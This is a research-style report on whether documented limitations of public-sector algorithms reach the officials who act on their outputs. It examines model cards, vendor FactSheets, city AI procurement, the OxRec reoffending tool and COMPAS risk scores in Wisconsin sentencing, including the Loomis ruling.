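# Whether documented limitations of algorithms reach the public officials who act on their outputs

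## What counts as a documented limitation, and whom it has to reach

Public agencies use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, who owes the state money, how closely to supervise an offender and whom the police should question. These algorithms range from formulas with a dozen inputs to large AI models. The people who build, sell or test them often write down where they fall short. A documented limitation is a written statement, made before or during use, that a system is inaccurate, untested, biased, unlawful or unsuitable in stated conditions. To change a decision, it normally has to reach the deciding official, meaning the caseworker, judge, police officer or other public servant who acts on the algorithm's output.

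Dutch probation officers needed a warning about the limitations of OxRec, a formula from Oxford University that estimates the chance that a person will reoffend within two years. They must fill it in for every case in which they advise prosecutors or courts. Before the probation service started using OxRec in 2018, its developers tested it on Dutch data. It was worse at distinguishing people who reoffended from those who did not than it had been in Sweden, whose data it was based on. In training, officers instead heard a podcast which said that their own judgment was about as reliable as tossing a coin and that they should not simply push OxRec aside. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate quotes the podcast in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), its report on a 2025 investigation. The Inspectorate found that the probation service had not explained the tool well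 enough for officers to judge when to trust it less.

Six cases bear on whether warnings of this kind reach the officials who need them, and whether those officials then decide differently. They are the COMPAS risk scores in Wisconsin courts, OxRec, facial recognition in police work, AI transcription in social work, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

### Who writes limitations down, and for whom

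The best-known format is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They complained that systematic errors in face recognition and similar systems had come to light only when the people affected reported them. They proposed that developers release a record of one or two pages with each model, stating who made it, what it is for, how they tested it, how well it performs for different groups of people and which uses to avoid. They based the list of uses to avoid on warning labels for food and toys. One of their sample cards, for a classifier that rates how toxic an online comment is, lists fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals as unintended uses.

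Mitchell and colleagues named seven groups of readers for model cards, including software developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model and the people it affects. A caseworker who handles the output every day does not clearly belong to any of the seven. They also conceded that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

OpenAI's model card for *Whisper*, which turns speech into text, is more specific than most. OpenAI warns that a transcript may contain words nobody spoke and that accuracy varies with language, accent and possibly the speaker's sex, race or age. It advises against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts". It also names AI researchers as the primary intended users, so a social worker whose case notes come from a Whisper-based product has no obvious reason to open the card. Fortune (2024) reported that medical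 centres were rushing to transcribe consultations with Whisper-based tools despite the warning. The remedy depends on whether the buyers had never seen the warning or had seen it and gone ahead.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the Hugging Face repository whose trained parameters anyone may download. All but two had a model card in January 2026, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. Much of the safety text, however, consisted of general warnings such as "may generate harmful content" and didn't describe the tests or the conditions in which the model had failed. Such a warning barely qualifies as a documented limitation, because without those conditions an official could read it and still not know which cases to treat differently.

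AI laboratories publish much longer documents called system cards, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as technical reports on the development, evaluation and deployment of AI systems, including their limitations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Large parts of it concern weapons, cyberattacks and the model's behaviour when it works on its own. The card also reports a more modest finding that would matter to a benefits office with a chatbot built on the model. When the model answers factual questions without looking anything up, it declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Somebody has to find that sentence and work out what it means for a claimant. *AI Transparency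 Atlas* (2025) reports that such information is scattered across papers, code repositories, cards and blog posts, and often goes out of date as the models change.

Vendor manuals come closest to reaching the officials who make the decisions. Northpointe (2011) wrote a field guide to COMPAS, its risk and needs assessment for offenders. Under its later name, equivant, the company wrote the *Practitioner’s Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) for criminal justice practitioners. It describes COMPAS Core as designed for offenders "recently removed from the community or currently in the community". Readers have to infer the limitation, which is that this description excludes someone ten years into a prison term. The company also sells COMPAS, which gives it a reason to prefer the positive wording.

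The remaining documents are written for people further from the front line. Validation studies test how well a tool predicts outcomes in a particular population, and researchers write them for other researchers and for the agency that commissioned the work. Agency staff write impact assessments for their own management and for regulators. European data protection law requires an impact assessment when an organisation profiles people as the probation service does, but the Inspectorate found that the service's assessment of its advisory work did not mention the algorithms. Government lawyers write legal advice, usually confidential, for the officials who design a scheme. A warning that a system is unlawful, rather than inaccurate, is most likely to appear in this advice, which a caseworker will probably never see.

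### The five stages

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a city a tool that predicts which applicants for home care are likely to end up in hospital within a year. The company has tested the tool only on people over 65.

1. **Written down.** The company states in its manual that it has not tested the tool on younger applicants.
2. **Received by the agency.** The city's purchasing office gets the manual and passes it to the home-care department.
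3. **Built into software and procedures.** The department has the software mark every applicant under 65, and it instructs staff to send those applicants a nurse.
4. **Shown to the deciding official.** A caseworker opens the file of a 34-year-old with multiple sclerosis. Next to a low risk score she sees a note that nobody has tested the tool at that age.
5. **Acted on.** She leaves the score out of account and orders the nurse's visit.

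The warning has worked if it changes how the caseworker weighs the score, even if she still refuses the application after the visit. If the department blocks the score for everyone under 65, she doesn't need the warning, because she won't see an unreliable score.

Most of the ways a warning gets lost are mundane. The purchasing office might file the manual and forward a two-page summary that leaves out the sentence about age. An investigator can prove such an omission by comparing the documents and finding the last one that contains the sentence. In a real case from Dutch probation, the manuals for three tools that assess men suspected or convicted of sexual offences require a combined score when staff use more than one of them, but the Inspectorate found that the service had never built the combined score into its software.

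A softened warning is passed on in weaker wording. For example, "not tested on people under 65" might become "performs best for older applicants", which sounds like praise. The evidence of softening is the two wordings, and preferably the drafts and emails in between, because a clumsy paraphrase and a deliberate one can look identical.

A software error can occur even when everyone involved has understood the warning perfectly. Suppose the city's programmer takes the applicant's age from the wrong field, so that the mark never appears. The paperwork will look in order, and only someone who compares the code with the specification, or tests it on cases with known answers, will find the fault. The Inspectorate checked OxRec's code this way and found that the service had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners.

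The hardest claim to establish is that an official read a warning and disregarded it. An investigator needs either proof that the warning was on the screen or the official's own testimony, and also some idea of what the official would have decided without the warning. Frequent agreement between officials and a tool is not enough, since they may agree because the tool is right. An experiment that shows the warning to some officials and not to others provides better evidence. If the two groups decide alike, possible explanations include automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence, and a warning too vague to use.

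### Reading the two usual figures: AUC and calibration

Limitations of risk tools are often reported as statistics, and an official who cannot interpret those statistics has not effectively been warned. One such statistic, AUC (short for "area under the curve"), measures how well a tool ranks people. It is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen person who reoffends above a randomly chosen person who does not. Suppose five people have scores of 60, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the people at 60 and 30 go on to reoffend. Pairing each reoffender with each non-reoffender makes six pairs. The person at 60 outranks all three non-reoffenders, and the person at 30 outranks the ones at 20 and 10 but not the one at 40. The tool ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.83. Ranking people at random would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and ranking them perfectly would give 1.

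Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates. If 100 people each have a predicted risk of 20 per cent, about 20 of them should reoffend. If only 10 do, the tool has predicted twice the actual rate. A tool can do well on AUC and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Halving all five predicted probabilities in the example above would change the calibration but leave the AUC at 0.83, because the ranking would stay the same. An agency that wants to pick the 50 riskiest files out of 500 mainly needs a good AUC, while a judge who reads "20 per cent" in a report needs good calibration. Neither measure guarantees a correct prediction for a particular individual.

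Both can get worse when an agency uses a tool on a new population. If fewer people in that population reoffend, the predicted percentages will be too high. This fault is the easier one to fix, and OxRec's developers fixed it for the Netherlands by lowering everyone's score in the same way.

Ranking is harder to correct. A tool's developers use past cases to decide how much weight to give each fact about a person, and the same fact may be less predictive elsewhere. Suppose that in the city where researchers developed a tool, 40 in 100 unemployed people reoffend, compared with 20 in 100 people with jobs. In a second city, the figures are 24 and 20. The two groups reoffend at nearly the same rate there, but the tool still gives unemployment its full weight, and lowering all the scores together doesn't change the order. OxRec had an AUC of 0.75 in the original Swedish study and 0.68 in the Dutch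 one, which means it ordered about 68 of every 100 pairs correctly, down from 75. On the scale the Inspectorate uses, that is a fall from "reasonable" to "limited".

A Dutch study of the STATIC-99R, one of the three sexual-offence tools, put its AUC at 0.74, but the researchers did not examine calibration. The probation service therefore cannot tell whether the scores it labels "high risk" deserve the label. This kind of limitation is a gap in the testing, which someone has to notice before anyone can document it.

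### Bought systems and systems built in-house

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI systems in the public sector come from private vendors. The people who know a purchased system's faults therefore work outside the agency that will use it. Vendors may invoke trade secrecy, and agencies often lack staff with the expertise to question what vendors tell them. The paper cites work by Brauneis and Goodman, who sent open-records requests to 42 US agencies and found that the agencies lacked basic information about their own systems, such as what data the developers had trained them on. Many reformers have therefore focused on the point of purchase. One result is the FactSheet, a 23-question disclosure form that the GovAI Coalition of US public agencies asks vendors to complete.

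Governments built both Robodebt and the Dutch benefits model in-house, so warnings did not have to pass from a vendor to a government. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income equally over 26 fortnights. The Dutch tax administration's model selected childcare benefit claims for closer checks. Inside a government, warnings still have to get from lawyers to managers and from analysts to caseworkers, but no vendor's trade secrets stand in the way. If procurement were the main obstacle, warnings should have travelled further in these two cases than in the others. However, this comparison is complicated because an agency that builds its own system may be no more willing than a vendor to hear bad news about its work.

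Researchers at Oxford published the OxRec formula for anyone to read, and the probation service put it into its own software, so OxRec belongs to neither group.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Nearly everything on record about the six cases comes from inquiries, lawsuits, inspections and journalism, which people start when they suspect something has gone wrong. The Inspectorate, for example, chose the probation service partly because of concerns about OxRec that the law professor Gijs van Dijck had published in 2020. When a caseworker notices a warning and orders a nurse's visit, nobody opens an inquiry, and the only record may be an ordinary-looking decision.

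So a tally of the six cases can't show how often warnings reach officials. Hindsight also distorts the tally, because a sentence that an inquiry has singled out looks far more conspicuous than it did to an official who read it on page 140 of a manual. The cases are much better evidence of how warnings get lost, because documents, code and testimony can establish that a sentence was present in one text and missing from the next, however common such losses are.

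## What vendors tell governments before a sale

An agency can ask a vendor about an algorithm's limitations before buying it, but in 2018 any answers were hard to find. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman report that they requested records on six widely used predictive programs in 23 states and almost never learned what policy judgments a program embodied or how well it worked. Over-broad trade secrecy claims were part of the reason, but Brauneis and Goodman did not consider trade secrets the biggest obstacle, because outsiders can usually judge a program without seeing its code. They wanted agencies to create proper records of what an algorithm was for and how they had tested it, and vendors to tell agencies how they had developed it. Without such records, an agency can't pass this information on to citizens or its own caseworkers.

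*Government AI Coalition*, a page by the GovAI Coalition, traces the coalition's origin to 2023, when staff of the city of San José, California, asked companies about privacy and data use and found them hesitant to answer. Staff elsewhere had the same complaint. About 50 agencies met in the first week of November 2023, and the coalition launched publicly in March 2024 with a set of templates that included the FactSheet. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the coalition has more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies.

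### What the coalition asks

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the technical details on the FactSheet "AI nutrition facts" in an article co-written by someone who worked for San José. The comparison is generous, because regulators prescribe what goes on a food label, whereas vendors fill in the FactSheet's open text boxes however they like.

The coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* asks vendors what data they used to train the system, under what conditions they tested it, how well it currently performs and what biases it has. It also asks whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or bias, and whether the agency may read the study. Under the heading "Poor Conditions", it asks for the system's limitations, the kinds of error it can make and the conditions that make those errors more likely. A full answer to this part would document the system's limitations in their most usable form.

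Vendors that join the GovAI Coalition's registry also pledge to complete a FactSheet for the AI systems they intend to sell to government and to keep it up to date.

### What vendors answered

Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, some public and some with restricted access. They scored them with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, which rates disclosure as minimal (1), partial (2) or substantive (3). Two members of the team scored the answers independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They read as experts in AI evaluation, reasoning that an answer with too little information for an expert would be no use to a purchasing officer either.

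The FactSheets did best on "use and context limitations", where 16 of the 39 earned the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score and 10 the middle one. Twenty-one contained no performance results, although in 18 of those the vendor mentioned a performance measure without giving a figure. None earned the top score for performance, which requires both results and an account of how the vendor obtained them. No vendor reported a test on a publicly available dataset, so an agency could neither repeat a test nor compare two products on the same cases.

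The vendors' wording shows the problem more clearly than the scores do. Kuehnert and colleagues quote the answers below from the vendors' FactSheets.

| Subject | What the vendor wrote | What a buyer would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | "tens of thousands of images" | Images of what, and from where? |
| Performance | "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | Which questions did the vendor use, and who marked the answers? |
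| Performance | "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time" | Are the reports correct? |
| Poor conditions | results "totally depend on the use case" | Which uses have gone badly? |
| Bias | "mandatory human review process" | Who reviews, and what do they look for? |

One of the more forthcoming vendors, which sold a chatbot for office staff, reported that 79.5 per cent of the chatbot's answers were correct and addressed the question, against a target of 90 per cent. A buyer can work out from this that about one answer in five falls short. But the vendor gave no methodology, so the buyer can't tell which kinds of question are likely to produce those failures. If they cluster in questions about, say, rarely used permits, staff need to double-check only those answers. If the failures are spread evenly, staff need to check everything, and the chatbot may save them little time.

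### Why vendors describe uses well and weaknesses badly

Vendors could score best on a category with "limitations" in its name while leaving out measured weaknesses largely because of what the category rewards. As Kuehnert and colleagues explain it, a vendor scores well by stating clearly what its tool should be used for, such as processing permit applications or spotting urban blight. The vendor of the hypothetical home-care tool could make its purpose clear by writing that it "predicts hospital admission among applicants for home care", without disclosing that nobody had tested it on people under 65. The caseworker with the 34-year-old applicant would still not know that the tool was untested on people that age.

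Writing a statement of purpose also takes little effort, while reporting an error rate requires a set of cases with known answers, time to run them and a willingness to publish the result. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, who gave several reasons why vendors withhold information.

Many vendors treat the FactSheet as advertising. One wanted "more opportunity to showcase what differentiates" its product, and another, from a very small company, was glad of any exposure. The coalition encouraged this by putting completed FactSheets in a searchable public registry, where they may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. Completing one has in practice become a condition for vendors that want to join the coalition or sell to its members. But the coalition has mainly checked that the boxes are filled in, not the quality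 of the answers, so vendors can be vague without penalty. A vendor that admits to 79.5 per cent accuracy appears in the same registry as one that claims "high accuracy". Some buyers are content with this. A finance specialist in a small city said in an interview that the programming did not matter, only how a product solved the problem.

Vendors also worry about who else will read their answers. In an earlier version of the form, *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, the coalition told them it might make the information public. Even without a registry, US public-records laws let anyone request documents a company has given to a government, and one vendor assumed that a competitor could obtain whatever it wrote. Small firms without lawyers seem to have worried most.

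Trade secrecy may explain why a vendor won't describe how its product works, but it is a weak reason for not disclosing how often the product fails. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they regarded their prompts, internal rules of thumb and methods of adapting a model as their competitive edge, and a rival could plausibly copy those. A rival would learn much less from the fact that a tool misreads one scanned form in ten.

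Finally, some vendors don't have the information. A company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4 cannot see what text the model was trained on. Several vendors described themselves as integrators rather than creators, and some suggested that the coalition add standard entries for the common models. This lack of access explains some of the poor scores on training data, but less of the missing information on performance. The same company can test its chatbot on 500 typical questions from residents and count the wrong answers, and it can pass on any limitations the model's developer has published.

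Those explanations leave open whether a vendor that reported no results ever ran a test. If it didn't, no limitation has been documented, and the agency's only remedy is to have someone test the product. If it did but withheld the results, any limitation they showed was documented but never reached the agency. The vendor's answers on the FactSheet would look the same in either case, and Kuehnert and colleagues deliberately drew no conclusions from the FactSheets about vendors' motives.

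All the vendors in the sample had chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme, so companies that avoid such schemes may well tell governments less. But the scores cover only what vendors put on a form that many of them expected to become public, and some may have told customers more in private.

### FactSheets as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that agencies expect the wrong thing of the FactSheet. In their view, it works poorly as an assessment of a product but reasonably well as a way to start a longer exchange, in which the vendor comes to trust the agency and tells it more. A privacy specialist in one city described a vendor that answered imperfectly but openly because it "felt safe in the relationship with us" and knew that the questions were not a trap. On this view, even an evasive answer is useful. When a vendor writes that it handles bias through mandatory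 human review, for example, the agency knows to ask what the reviewers do.

They therefore advise the coalition not to award any certificate of quality based on FactSheets alone, and advise agencies not to rely on FactSheets for technical evaluation. That evaluation would have to come from independent audits, trial runs and the agency's own tests.

This advice is sensible, but the evidence about conversations between agencies and vendors is thin. It comes from interviews with vendors and officials, and Kuehnert and colleagues did not compare what agencies knew before and after their follow-up questions. Purchasing rules may also limit these conversations. The GovAI Coalition keeps private companies out of activities that may involve procurement so that the companies are not disqualified from later bids, which suggests that an agency can't always talk freely with a vendor it may buy from.

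Conversations also leave poor records. Suppose the home-care vendor tells the purchasing officer on a call that it has never tried its tool on younger applicants. Unless she writes this down and sends it to the home-care department, only she will know, and the city will lose the information when she changes jobs. A FactSheet stays on file even if it is disappointing, so an agency that follows the advice would need to add the vendor's later answers to the same file or to the contract.

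### How a city buys AI

Whether anyone asks follow-up questions depends on how the purchase is organised. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. The coalition was just starting, and only three of the cities had changed their purchasing practices specifically for AI, so the interviews cover roughly the first year of these efforts. Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves.

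Johnson and colleagues identify six common steps in a full competitive purchase: planning, publicly requesting proposals, scoring bids, negotiating a contract, putting the system into use and overseeing it. Cities use much the same process to buy school buses and pencils. In one city, ten employees scored each bid from 1 to 15 on several criteria, such as the qualifications of the vendor's team and its project plan. They then met to choose three finalists for a live demonstration.

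Several city employees had learned much of what they knew about AI from vendors' sales demonstrations. Vendors did not volunteer basic facts about their systems. One city's team bought a chatbot without considering that it might give residents false information, and inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled system, which made it hard to test the system on local cases first. Once harm came to light, some employees regretted the terms they had agreed to.

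The people who review a purchase are mostly specialists in procurement, law and IT. In some cities the IT department must approve all new software, while in others departments such as the police can buy technology without consulting it. Even where IT reviews were compulsory, staff traditionally checked whether software was secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other systems. Those checks suit a program that either calculates a parking fine correctly or does not, but a risk model can pass all of them and still be wrong about a large share of the people it scores.

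Several cities had therefore copied questions from the FactSheet into their requests for proposals, and three had set up a separate AI review. The reviewers soon found that they also had to judge the answers. A privacy manager in a large city, whom Johnson and colleagues call Jennifer, said that her department asked vendors for figures such as R-squared, a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes a model accounts for, but had no way of knowing whether the reply was good. She wanted somebody to set thresholds, but the reform initiatives had left that to each city. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), by Zick, Kortz and colleagues, makes the same point about Canada and Brazil, whose technical checklists only an AI expert can complete, and governments do not have enough experts. Staff who receive information about a limitation can thus fail to pass it on because they can't interpret it.

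Reviewers' authority matters as much as their expertise, because what a vendor discloses seems to depend partly on whether the person asking can cancel the sale. Rebecca, who ran data and analytics in a medium-sized city, turned down a product when the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". Her city council had made AI reviews mandatory, and she had the power to refuse. Elsewhere reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards. Vendors refused requests to break accuracy down by demographic group, and some would not say whether they would train their models on the city's data.

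### Purchases that skip the review

A city can ask the right questions in every competitive purchase and still use a good deal of AI that nobody asked about, because most cities let employees spend up to a set amount on a government purchasing card at their own discretion. A procurement director described these thresholds as a way to sort purchases by risk, using price as the measure. Price is a poor guide to the risk of AI, since a free chatbot that a caseworker uses to summarise a family's file may do more harm than an expensive system for routing snow ploughs.

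Companies, foundations and universities donate other tools. Palantir, a data-analysis company, donated predictive policing software to New Orleans. Cities also "piggyback", adopting a contract that another government has already negotiated with the vendor. This saves months of work, but the city often does not renegotiate the terms. It then relies on the vendor's assurances about the other government's residents, though nobody may have tested the product on the city's own population.

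Vendors also add AI to products that cities already have under contract. Employees in several cities described AI features that they struggled to switch off in software they could not do without. One city stopped paying for Zoom, the video-meeting service, because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. This happens in federal agencies too. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that some agencies had awarded contracts to obtain AI, while in other cases industry had introduced it to them.

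Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire AI more often by these routes than through formal competitions. Interviews in seven cities can't establish the exact share, but even a substantial minority of acquisitions would limit the FactSheet's reach, because most cities that use it attach it to formal bids. A few cities have closed part of the gap. One sends even donated tools through its central procurement review, and another built its AI review into its online purchasing system.

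### From the purchasing file to the caseworker

When a vendor discloses a limitation, the document goes to the purchasing, IT, legal or privacy staff who handle the sale. Of the 19 city employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed, 16 worked in IT or innovation departments, two in management and budget and one in human resources. The agency staff in the FactSheet study held similar posts. Neither team interviewed caseworkers, police officers or others who act on a tool's output. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed a vendor's disclosures from the purchasing file to those users and checked what they had been told.

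The indirect evidence is mostly discouraging. Training is an obvious occasion to explain when a tool should not be trusted, but employees in two cities complained that vendors had not trained staff adequately. Some officials responsible for overseeing AI did not know which tools their colleagues were using, so they could hardly have warned them. One employee believed that the city had never bought anything involving AI, although other employees there knew it had.

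Warnings could also come from inside the agency, once it has used a tool for a while. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked well. The vendor provided no performance results or advice on how to obtain them, so Hana, an IT analyst, and her colleagues devised their own measures. Such warnings do not depend on the vendor, but they require skills and time that many of the employees did not think their cities had.

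In the clearest success in the interviews, a vendor of autonomous drones told a city about the conditions in which its technology was less accurate, and the city changed its usage policy to keep the drones out of those environments. Johnson and colleagues do not report what drone operators did afterwards.

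## COMPAS in Wisconsin courts

Judges in Wisconsin are better placed than most officials to receive warnings about an algorithm, because its scores reach them in a written report that can include such warnings. Northpointe, now called equivant, developed the algorithm, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), in 1998. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections has used it statewide since 2012. COMPAS rates an offender's risk of committing further crimes from his criminal record and his answers to a questionnaire. It also has needs scales, which describe problems a probation officer might help with, such as addiction, debt or unstable housing.

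Corrections staff attach the COMPAS results to the presentence report, which describes an offender's background. Because most defendants plead guilty and have no trial, judges learn most of what they know about them from this report.

### What a score from 1 to 10 means

The judge sees a chart with three bars, each running from 1 to 10, for risk before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that these numbers are deciles. The company sorts the raw scores of a comparison group of offenders, called a norm group, from lowest to highest and cuts the list into ten roughly equal parts. In its national group of 7,381 offenders, raw scores for general reoffending between 0.2 and 0.4 made up the eighth part, so a man with a raw score of 0.3 gets an 8. About 70 per cent of the group fall in lower parts and about 20 per cent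 in higher ones. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

A score of 8 is a rank within a norm group, not an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, and the share of people at that rank who reoffend depends on the group. If most of the norm group do not reoffend, perhaps 30 in 100 people with an 8 will. In a group of persistent offenders, it might be 70. Northpointe warns in the guide that a low score for violence may not indicate a low risk if the norm group is highly violent. Agencies could choose among eight norm groups, such as men on probation or women in jail, so the same man might score 8 against probationers and 5 against prisoners.

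The guide also lists seven studies of how well COMPAS predicts, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74. Northpointe regards 0.70 to 0.75 as moderate to strong. The studies come from Michigan, New York and California, and none is from Wisconsin. Even with a Wisconsin AUC, a judge could not work out how many people with a score of 8 reoffend, because AUC measures only how well the scores rank people by risk.

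### What COMPAS was for

Northpointe wrote in the guide that agencies use COMPAS to inform decisions about the placement, supervision and case management of offenders. In 2019 equivant said its software had modules for pretrial, jail, probation, prison, parole and community corrections work. Neither description mentions choosing a sentence, although "placement" is vague enough to cover it.

One judge used COMPAS to choose a sentence and then heard from its designer. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) describes the case of Paul Zilly, a construction worker with a methamphetamine habit who had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools. At his sentencing in Barron County on 15 February 2013, the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer had agreed to a plea deal. But Judge James Babler had seen Zilly's COMPAS scores, which rated him at high risk of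 violence and medium risk of general reoffending. Babler called the assessment "about as bad as it could be", although one of the scores was only medium. He overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

A public defender appealed and called as a witness Tim Brennan, the statistician who had co-founded Northpointe and created COMPAS. Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. "I wanted to stay away from the courts," he said, though he had "gradually softened" as he realised how many decisions courts make. He still disliked the idea of basing a decision on COMPAS alone. On 14 November 2013 Babler cut the prison term to 18 months, and said that without COMPAS he would probably have given that sentence in the first place.

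By the judge's estimate, the score had added six months to what would have been an 18-month sentence. Few cases offer such direct evidence that a score changed a decision and that evidence of a documented limitation reversed the change. However, the judge, Babler, gave his estimate nine months after the sentencing, and he would apparently have exceeded the prosecutor's recommendation even without the score. He also took the limitation into account only after the tool's designer testified, and most defendants cannot arrange such testimony.

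In *Connecting the Dots*, a Northpointe white paper on sentencing, Brennan and Ilarraza (2015) listed "length of sentence" first among the decisions that risk and needs assessments should inform. They recommended "more incarceration" for high-risk offenders and shorter sentences or community alternatives for low-risk ones. They wanted fewer people in prison overall and told judges to keep their discretion. But a judge who followed the white paper would have treated a high score as a reason for a longer sentence, and Wisconsin's corrections department was telling judges the opposite.

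### The warning in Eric Loomis's report

The department's warning became famous through the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had charged Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three bars of its chart.

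The presentence report contained instructions for reading those bars. The assessment was meant to identify offenders who would benefit from programmes and to help set the conditions of supervision. The department added that "risk scores are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or to decide who goes to prison. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS* slides for other agencies likewise list "In/Out Decision Tool" among the things COMPAS is not. The department, which had bought the algorithm, wrote a stricter warning than the vendor did.

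At the hearing in August 2013, the prosecutor told the court that Loomis's high scores were all "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision), and the risk assessment. Horne sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision, according to *State v. Loomis*, an unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*.

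Horne received the warning in the same document as the score, as Loomis's lawyers pointed out in their *Reply Brief* (2015). It is less clear whether he acted on it. Ruling out probation comes very close to deciding that someone will go to prison, a decision the department had said the scores were not for. At a later hearing, Horne said he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his other findings, and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it.

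That may be true. Loomis had 12 earlier arrests and had gone back into custody at least five times while on parole, and Horne also held the shooting against him. But nobody can check Horne's account, and a judge whose sentence is under challenge because of a score has a reason to remember the score as unimportant. Saying that the scores corroborated his view of Loomis's past is also a weak defence, because COMPAS calculates its risk scores largely from criminal history. Horne was therefore counting much of the same history twice.

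### The written advisement

On 13 July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence and allowed judges to go on considering COMPAS, with conditions. It adopted the department's two limits, so that scores may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It added that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must state these limits in a written advisement, which should also give the judge five cautions:

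- The developer treats COMPAS as proprietary and has not disclosed how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores rest on data about groups, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population. Agencies must keep checking such tools and updating the norm groups as populations change.
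- Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing. It was meant for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

The statement about the national sample was already out of date for new cases. In a notice titled *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), the Wisconsin Department of Corrections had told users that from 25 January it would rank offenders against Wisconsin norm groups. The main one contained 76,776 assessments from the state. The court heard arguments in the Loomis case in April and still described the comparison as national. This was correct for Loomis's 2013 score but not for the offenders whose reports would carry the advisement.

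The other half of that caution remained accurate, because norming only shows where an offender ranks among people in Wisconsin. To validate the tool, researchers have to follow those people and count how many at each score reoffend.

The court thought an advisement would be enough mainly because judges who know a tool's weaknesses can decide how much weight to give it. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The court compared them with corrections staff, whom the department expects to disagree with a risk score in about 10 per cent of cases. Horne had known about the department's two limits because they were in the report, and the court treated its own third limit as following from those. He had not known about the five cautions. The court considered this harmless because the cautions are meant to stop judges from giving a score too much weight, and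 Horne had, by his own account, given it little or none.

So the ruling depends on a judge's memory of his reasoning, and the court's new rules would not produce better evidence in the next case. A judge has to explain the factors besides COMPAS, but not how she interpreted the warning. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. That would have shown appeal courts whether a judge had understood the cautions. Abrahamson also wrote that the Supreme Court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers, and they had refused a brief from Northpointe.

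### How much to discount a score

The *Harvard Law Review* comment objected that the advisement encourages judges to be sceptical without telling them how sceptical to be. A judge given a score of 8 reads that the formula is secret, that studies have raised questions about minority offenders and that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin. She might treat the 8 as a 7, as a 5 or as worthless. None of the five cautions contains a figure or names a study, and she cannot tell from the lack of validation whether the score is likely to be too high or too low.

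The comment also predicted that judges would find a score hard to ignore. People tend to anchor on a number they have seen, even when the evidence behind it is weak, so a judge may lengthen a sentence without realizing that the score is the reason. The prediction is based on general psychology research, not on observations of Wisconsin judges.

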